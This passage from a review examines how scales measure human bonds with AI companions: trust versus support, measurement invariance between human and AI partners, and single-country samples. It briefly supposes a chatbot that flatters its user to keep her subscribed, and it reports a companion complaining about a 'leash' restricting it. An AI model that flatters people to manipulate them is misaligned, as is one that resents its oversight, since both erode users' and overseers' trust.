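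The jangle fallacy is harder to spot because it requires comparing the items themselves. The belief that an AI cares about its user appears in at least four scales under four different names:

| Name of the score | Item |
|---|---|
| Emotional realism (Affective Bonding Inventory) | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" |
| Connective Coordination (Machine Companionship Scale) | My connection with the companion "involves mutual care" |
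| Human-like trust | AI "cares about our well-being" |
| Perceived support (Hu's adaptation) | "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for" |

A user who comes to believe that her chatbot cares will score higher on all four. If researchers gave people the last two scales and found that trust in AI predicts support from AI, part of that result would come from asking nearly the same question twice.

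### What researchers have tested together

To show that two dimensions differ, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Li and colleagues' third sample comes closest to doing this for several dimensions at once, although participants without an AI lover had to imagine one. The table gives correlations from its 205 participants.

| | Passion | Intimacy | Commitment | Trust | Emotional dependence |
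|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | .67 | .63 | .66 | – | .38 |
| Emotional dependence | .53 | .43 | .49 | .38 | – |
| Instrumental dependence | .10 | .00 | .00 | −.18 | .45 |
| Support for AI romance in general | .60 | .61 | .58 | .58 | .46 |

Instrumental dependence, or reliance on AI for practical tasks, is distinct from love. People who trusted AI more were slightly less dependent in this way, which is further evidence that respondents weren't agreeing with every item. Emotional dependence is also fairly distinct from trust and love.

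Trust and love are much harder to separate. Their correlations with each other (.63 to .67) are only slightly higher than their correlations with support for AI romance in general (.58 to .61), which is an opinion and not a bond. We would expect this pattern if general warmth towards AI lovers influenced all the answers. But that warmth doesn't seem to fully explain the link, because trust and passion would still correlate at about .49 among people with equal support for AI romance.

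Correlations like these can't show whether trust and passion respond to different things, but Niu's experiment can, because each participant rated four characters. The real person scored highest on trust but not on men's passion ratings, and women reported particularly high intimacy with the anime man. If all the scales measured only general liking, the same character should have scored highest on each. The ratings were first impressions of strangers, so they show that people can separate these judgments but not that long-term users do.

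The survey by Manoli and colleagues, of people who already used companions, gives similar evidence that cognitive trust can be told apart from love. Replika users reported much more love than ChatGPT users but almost the same confidence in the chatbot's performance. The evidence is weaker for affective trust, which was also higher among Replika users.

The Affective Bonding Inventory provides weaker evidence of the same sort. Among users who had been in a romantic relationship with a person, those who were more satisfied with it scored higher on emotional realism (.14) and lower on separation anxiety (−.13). A single general factor couldn't easily produce links in opposite directions. But both links are small, and they come from a long list of exploratory comparisons.

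Studies of general AI use have also measured trust and dependence together. The two correlate at .60 among the university students in *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* and at .42 in *Psychological mechanisms of perceived technological dependence on generative artificial intelligence tools*. Neither correlation is high enough to suggest they are the same. But these studies concern reliance on a useful technology, so they can't show whether trusting a companion is separate from needing it emotionally.

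Most formal tests with users of companion apps have examined whether a bond differs from its possible causes and effects. *Loneliness to consumption intention* found that an emotional bond with the AI was distinct from loneliness, escapism and plans to keep using the app, with all HTMT ratios below .80. It measured the bond as a single construct, so it couldn't show whether the bond has separable parts.

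No published study seems to have used established scales to measure trust, support, romance, attachment and dependence in the same companion users. *A Measurement Toolkit for Assessing Emotional and Relational Engagement With AI* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three scales developed together, covering how people use AI, how unique they find the interaction, and the qualities of the relationship. The conference abstract gives no correlations between the three, and the scales don't correspond to these five dimensions. The missing comparisons include those between support and attachment, and between the strength of attachment and difficulty adapting to change, which Lakhan wants to measure separately.

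The most important gap in the research is probably whether trust can be told apart from support, because the two are close in theory and their items overlap. Someone who finds her chatbot comforting every night but suspects that it flatters her to keep her subscribed should score high on support and low on trust. To find such people, researchers would need trust and support scales that don't both include items on whether the AI cares. They could also run an experiment in which some users learn that the company reads their chats. If the two dimensions are distinct, trust should fall more than the feeling of having been comforted.

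## Whether scales made for human partners carry over to AI

Suppose a woman rates her trust in her best friend at 5 out of 7 and her trust in her AI companion at 5 too. These scores mean she trusts them equally only if the questions work the same way for a friend and a chatbot. A scale can be reliable and separate trust from support and romance without meeting that condition.

### What each dimension assumes about a partner

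Deri and colleagues defined the ten dimensions for relationships between people, so each definition takes something about the partner for granted.

| Dimension | What the partner needs | An AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Information to share and an ability to learn | Fits well, though what it learns about the user depends on its memory |
| Power | Resources or influence | Can influence the user, but the user can delete it |
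| Status | Regard that is worth having | Users can admire it, but may discount its praise of them |
| Trust | An opportunity to let someone down | Can give wrong answers; whether it can betray anyone is less clear |
| Support | Some means of helping | Can console a user but can't lend a ladder |
| Romance | Sexual interest or a wish for a life together | Can express both |
| Similarity | An age, an income, a place in society | Has these only as part of a persona |
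| Identity | Membership of a group that matters to it | Has this only as part of a persona |
| Fun | An ability to enjoy things | Can joke; users differ on whether it enjoys the joke |
| Conflict | A will that someone can oppose | Can disagree, but the user can usually tell it to stop |

A perceived bond depends on whether the user sees these qualities in the companion. Someone who thinks her chatbot enjoys their jokes can rate it high on fun, whether or not it does enjoy them. This reasoning is harder to apply to similarity, identity and conflict.

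Users can choose how similar an AI companion is to them, whereas two friends discover that they are the same age and earn about the same. If a 34-year-old nurse creates a companion with her own age, job and home town, and then rates it as similar to her, her answer describes settings she chose. Sociologists study similarity partly because similar people are more likely to meet and become friends, and that explanation does not apply to a partner whose age the user typed in.

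Shared identity requires a group that both parties belong to. A chatbot can say it supports the user's football team, but it won't anxiously watch a match on its own. Members of a forum for companion users may well feel part of a group, but they share that identity with one another, not with their chatbots.

Friends quarrel because each keeps wanting something the other objects to. Users can often end a quarrel with a chatbot by changing its instructions, and when they can't, the company may be preventing it. The Replika users who thought a filter was overriding their companion didn't think their conflict was with the companion. A high conflict score could reflect conflict with the companion or with the company.

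### Definitions that run one way

A dimension's meaning can change when researchers adapt it to AI, as in the study of companion roles on Reddit by Agarwal and colleagues, which gives two sets of definitions. The paper's list of dimensions stays close to the 2018 wording. There, trust means that "one party is willing to rely on the other", and either party could be the one who relies. In their prompt for the language model, the human relies on the AI.

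They changed the definition of power in a similar way. Between people, either party may have more resources or influence. In the prompt, power means the AI can control or influence the human. Support also became one-way, with the AI giving it and the human receiving it.

These definitions leave out much of what users do. A user who resets her companion's personality after an argument has a great deal of power over it, but the prompt's definition doesn't count this as power. Comforting a companion that seems sad doesn't count as support either. If a researcher found less power in these posts than in conversations between people, the difference could come entirely from leaving out the user's power over the companion while counting power in both directions between people.

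The prompt's examples drift further from the original meanings:

- For power, a user wants a companion to push them out of procrastination. But the definition concerns influence "regardless of their willingness", and this user is asking for it.
- For similarity, a companion knows that the user is Greek and slips some Greek into the chat. This shows a companion adapting to its user, which it could do for anyone.
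- For identity, a user waits until the companions have a good grasp of the user's personality and needs. No group appears in the example.
- For conflict, a companion complains about a "leash" and a "collar" that restrict it. It seems to object to its limits more than to anything the user thinks.

The identity label carries over least well. Agarwal and colleagues found it most often with companions in the role of a twin, and they interpret this as users experiencing the companion as part of their own sense of self. This is closer to what psychologists call overlap between self and other than to the shared membership that the dimension originally described, though it may be a real feature of these bonds.

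### Items that fail when "AI" replaces "partner"

Questionnaires have the same problem, and it is easier to see in them because each item names something specific. Li and colleagues describe "buy or receive gifts" and "visit each other's homes" as nonsensical items for AI. They are clearly right about home visits, but the gift item is less certain because Replika users can pay to change how their companion looks, and some may think of a new outfit as a present.

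Items that don't apply to a chatbot still count toward a user's score. Suppose a ten-item love scale includes two things a chatbot can't do, such as visiting the user's home, and every user rates those items 1. Even someone who gives the other eight items the maximum of 7 will average only 5.8. A researcher might then report that people love their AI companions less than their spouses, when the difference comes from those two items.

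Writing new items solves this problem but can change what a scale measures. After pilot studies, Li and colleagues kept the six styles of love but changed the meaning of two. Eros is passionate, romantic love in scales for human partners, but they removed passion and excitement from the AI version and kept only attraction to the lover's appearance. They also changed Pragma from the suitability of a human partner's family or education to the AI's usefulness.

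The same score on the human scale and the AI scale can mean different things. If a man scores 6 on Eros for both his wife and his AI lover, he is passionate about his wife, and he cares how the AI looks. If he also scores 6 on Pragma for both, he thinks his wife has a suitable background and the AI is good at solving problems.

The measure of mania changed unintentionally. The human scale includes an item on finding it hard to concentrate on other things since falling in love, which also makes sense for an AI. But the factor analysis kept only items about possessiveness, so a user who thinks about his AI lover all day but doesn't mind sharing it will score low. Li and colleagues suggest that love for an AI may differ from love for a person in this respect. The change may also have resulted from keeping only the four items with the highest loadings, in a sample where many people were imagining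 the relationship.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the different items prevent direct comparisons with human love. They could have preserved more comparability, since only three of their 24 items clearly depend on the lover being an AI. One is about leaving at any time "because my AI lover is not human", and two are about jealousy of "other users". Most of the others would work for a husband or wife, and the Pragma item on housework suits a spouse better than a chatbot.

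### What has to stay the same

Even when an item makes sense for both partners, people may answer it differently for reasons unrelated to the bond. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Factor analysis treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

item = intercept + loading × factor + error

If the factor is trust, the loading is how much the answer rises with each extra point of trust. The intercept is the answer we expect from someone whose trust is zero. Error is whatever else affects the answer, such as a misread question.

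Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural:** the same items belong to the same factors for both kinds of partner.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly trust in a friend and trust in an AI relate to something else, such as disclosure.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

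To test these levels, researchers fit one model to the ratings of human and AI partners, forcing first the loadings and then also the intercepts to be equal. If the fit gets clearly worse at either step, that level of invariance fails. A common rule is that the CFI shouldn't fall by more than .01.

Here is an invented example. A user's true trust in her friend and in her AI companion is 5. Three items measure it, all with a loading of 0.8 and all but one with an intercept of 1.0. The exception is the item on repeating what she has said to people she knows. A chatbot has no contact with those people, so she would give this item a fairly high rating even if she didn't trust the chatbot at all. Its intercept for the AI is 2.5. Leaving out error, her answers are:

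| Item | Friend | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest with me | 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 | 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 |
| Wants what is best for me | 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 | 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 |
| Would not repeat what I say to people I know | 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 | 2.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.5 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **5.5** |

She appears to trust the AI more, although she trusts both equally. The same error can also hide a real difference. If both averages were 5.0, her actual trust in the AI would be only about 4.4.

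Coefficient alpha can't detect a uniform shift in answers to one item between ratings of a friend and ratings of an AI. Adding 1.5 to everyone's answer on that item leaves the correlations between items unchanged, so alpha could be equally high for both.

Unequal loadings cause a different problem, because the same difference in trust changes answers more for one partner than for the other. For example, people confess their worst mistakes to a friend more as they trust the friend more, so an item about such confessions might have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1.0. With a chatbot, people may confess simply because nobody will judge them, so the loading might be 0.2 and the intercept 4.0. Someone whose trust is 5 would answer 5.0 for both partners, but someone whose trust is 3 would answer 3.4 for the friend and 4.6 for the chatbot. The item is therefore a much weaker measure of trust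 in the chatbot than of trust in the friend.

If only one or two items work differently for AI and human partners, researchers can allow for those differences and base the comparison on the other items. This works less well when many items differ, because it is hard to tell which ones to rely on.

### Rating a friend, a partner and an AI

The most direct test would be to have the same people rate a friend, a romantic partner and an AI companion on the same items. Comparing each person's three ratings would reduce the effect of a habit of choosing high answers, because that habit affects all three.

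Attachment researchers already use the Relationship Structures questionnaire (ECR-RS), which respondents answer separately for each relationship. It has nine items about "this person", six on avoidance and three on anxiety, such as "I'm afraid that this person may abandon me". In *Are one's attachment avoidance toward a particular person and his/her placement*, Umemura, Siroňová and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 1,104 young Czech adults, 633 of whom had a romantic partner.

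| | Mother | Father | Friend | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, average (1 to 7) | 3.53 | 4.38 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| Avoidance, alpha | .92 | .89 | .89 | .86 |
| Anxiety, average (1 to 7) | 1.71 | 2.09 | 2.58 | 2.69 |
| Anxiety, alpha | .73 | .81 | .88 | .84 |

The Czech participants kept the most distance from their fathers and worried most about losing their partners. A single score for "attachment to people" would not show this difference. The scores for particular relationships also seem fairly stable, since *Ghosts from the Nursery* reports average test-retest correlations of .65 for romantic partners and .80 for parents.

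In the Czech sample, avoidance toward one person correlated with avoidance toward another at only .13 to .22. For anxiety, the range was .25 to .42. Yang and Oshio found lower correlations between attachment toward AI and toward people (.00 for avoidance and .17 for anxiety). These might suggest that bonds with AI are unlike human ones, but for avoidance the difference from the Czech figures is small.

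Umemura and colleagues fitted a separate model for each kind of relationship, and the items formed the expected factors each time. This supports configural invariance but doesn't show that the intercepts are equal, so even the comparison between fathers and partners relies on the assumption that they are.

The Czech participants also answered the six questions about attachment figures that Yang and Oshio later asked about AI. On average, they named a friend in answer to 37% of the questions. The average for AI among Yang and Oshio's 56 participants works out at 36%. This similarity is weak evidence that AI is as important as a friend, because the two samples come from different countries and a third of the AI total comes from the single question about advice. A raised intercept for that question would produce this pattern.

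No published study seems to have tested whether a multi-item scale works the same way for people's human partners as for an AI companion they know well. The closest is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, in which 101 Replika users rated eight targets in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand they often bought from, an app they often used and their Replika. For each, they rated whether they could count on it "when things go wrong", how satisfied they were with the relationship, and how close they felt. They rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

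Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three questions. But each question is a separate one-item measure, so researchers can't estimate the loadings and intercepts they would need to test whether it works the same way for a chatbot as for a person. The question about counting on the partner is especially doubtful, because a chatbot is always available.

Availability can't explain the whole result, though, because the circles don't mention it and they gave the same ranking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also describes a similar study in which ChatGPT users ranked the AI below all their human relationships. ChatGPT is always available too, so something else must have put Replika above a close friend. The sample, which came from Replika forums, may be part of the explanation. These users felt about as close to colleagues and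 acquaintances as to apps and brands, so some may have had weak ties with people.

Using separate groups makes comparison harder. Masterson and colleagues gave the same survey to AI users, people in long-distance relationships and people with a partner nearby, changing only "partner" to "chatbot" for the AI users. They tried to match the groups on age and length of relationship, but the AI users were still older than those with a partner nearby. The human relationships were supposed to have lasted between 7 and 18 months, yet they averaged almost two years.

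Masterson and colleagues also dropped an item about love from their satisfaction scale because it fitted poorly with the others. The paper doesn't show whether the item fitted poorly in all three groups or only among the AI users. A poor fit only among the AI users would suggest that people can be satisfied with a chatbot without loving it, and that the original scale doesn't carry over.

A better study would need several items for each dimension and a few hundred people who have a friend, a romantic partner and an AI companion. Finding them may be the hardest part, since only 204 of the 673 participants in the survey for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* were in a romantic relationship. Researchers could instead ask everyone about a friend and an AI, and ask about a partner only if the person has one. They would also need to vary the order of the relationships, because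 people may judge a chatbot differently just after thinking about their partner.

### Human scales or new ones

Banks argues for measuring companionship with machines on its own terms, without assuming that the bond works exactly as a human one does. She doesn't consider the bond any less real. She rejects the label "parasocial", the usual term for one-sided ties to celebrities and fictional characters, and writes that "one of those agents is synthetic, but the relational dynamics are not".

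Two studies suggest that scales made for human partners miss things users value. In interviews by Manoli and colleagues, users were drawn to their chatbots' constant availability and endless tolerance. In Masterson's study, participants with AI companions brought up privacy unprompted, and nobody with a human partner did. A scale for couples is unlikely to include any of these, since no human partner is always available.

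The argument for using human scales is that we otherwise can't answer the questions people most want answered, such as whether an AI companion comforts its user as much as a friend would. Masterson and colleagues found that people who felt more intimacy were more satisfied with the relationship (β = 0.56), and that this association did not differ significantly between AI and human partners. They conclude that established models of human intimacy apply to AI. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because groups of 50 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

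*Beyond Overlap* defends a third option, using pictures instead of words. Its scale for including AI in the self shows circles that vary in overlap, distance, centrality and size. The paper argues that such pictures work for any target because they show abstract relations, and researchers have already used similar ones to measure people's connection with nature. But the paper defines overlap with AI as sharing thinking, knowledge and decisions, while someone choosing a picture for their marriage is more likely to have intimacy in mind. The same picture may therefore mean different things for an AI and a spouse, and the study tested invariance only between men and women.

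The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. Banks checked her scale against measures adapted from research on people, including the overlapping circles and a loneliness scale. Although she designed her 12 items for AI, none of them mentions a machine. "My connection with [name] is a strong bond" could apply just as well to a sister. But nobody seems to have asked the same people to answer the items about both a friend and an AI, which would be an inexpensive way to test Banks's claim that the bonds differ.

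Scales with some items shared with human-relationship scales and some specific to AI would let researchers both compare AI companions with human partners and measure what is particular to AI, as long as they score the two sets of items separately. A total that included items on privacy and availability would not be comparable with a total for marriage.

### Feeling cared for by a program

Some items make sense for both human and AI partners but can mean two different things when the partner is an AI. "She cares about me", said of a friend, usually means both that she behaves kindly and that she has feelings behind the kindness. A user can believe that an AI behaves kindly without believing that it has feelings.

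The people Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Manoli and colleagues call this tension "bounded personhood". It fits the profiles found by Sahandi and Banks, in which even the users with the closest bonds did not, on average, agree that their AI could feel.

Two users can both rate "the AI genuinely cares about me" 6 out of 7 and mean different things. One may believe that the AI has feelings for her, while the other knows it is a program and means only that it treats her kindly. A researcher who took both answers literally would think the second user was deluded, and one who took both figuratively would miss the first user's belief.

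Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, surveyed 82 Replika users and 135 people who didn't use companion chatbots. In both groups, people who saw chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also thought that a relationship with one was better for social life and self-esteem. Seeing a mind in a chatbot may make the relationship more beneficial, or users who benefit from a chatbot may come to see more of a mind in it.

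The comparison between users and non-users also has an invariance problem. Users rated what their relationship with Replika had done for them, while non-users rated what they imagined such a relationship would do. This difference may account for some of the gap in their answers.

Researchers could separate the two meanings of care with two items, "I feel cared for when I talk to [name]" and "[name] is able to care about people". Nearly everyone would agree with the second item about a friend, so it would add almost no information there, but it would distinguish the two users above when asked about an AI. Asking only the first would make comparison with friends easier but hide a difference that matters for understanding the bond.

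### One country at a time

Most of the new scales were tested on people from only one country or a few. Li and colleagues recruited all their participants in mainland China, and *Beyond Overlap* tested its pictures on Chinese students and employees. Masterson and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States. Banks recruited most of her participants from Britain and the United States and required English as a first language, because a translation would need its own testing.

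This makes it risky to combine results. Li's AI love scores and American scores for human love involve different partners, countries, languages and items, so a difference between the scores could come from any of the four.

Li and colleagues face this problem when they explain why their participants scored lowest on Ludus, or love as a game. Earlier research found the same for human love among Chinese students, and Li and colleagues suggest that collectivist cultures discourage playful love with AI as well. That is possible, but people everywhere may dislike the idea of a playful AI romance, and a study in one country can't rule that out. If people in China and the United States rated both a human partner and an AI on the same items, researchers could test whether the items work equally well in both languages before attributing a difference to culture.
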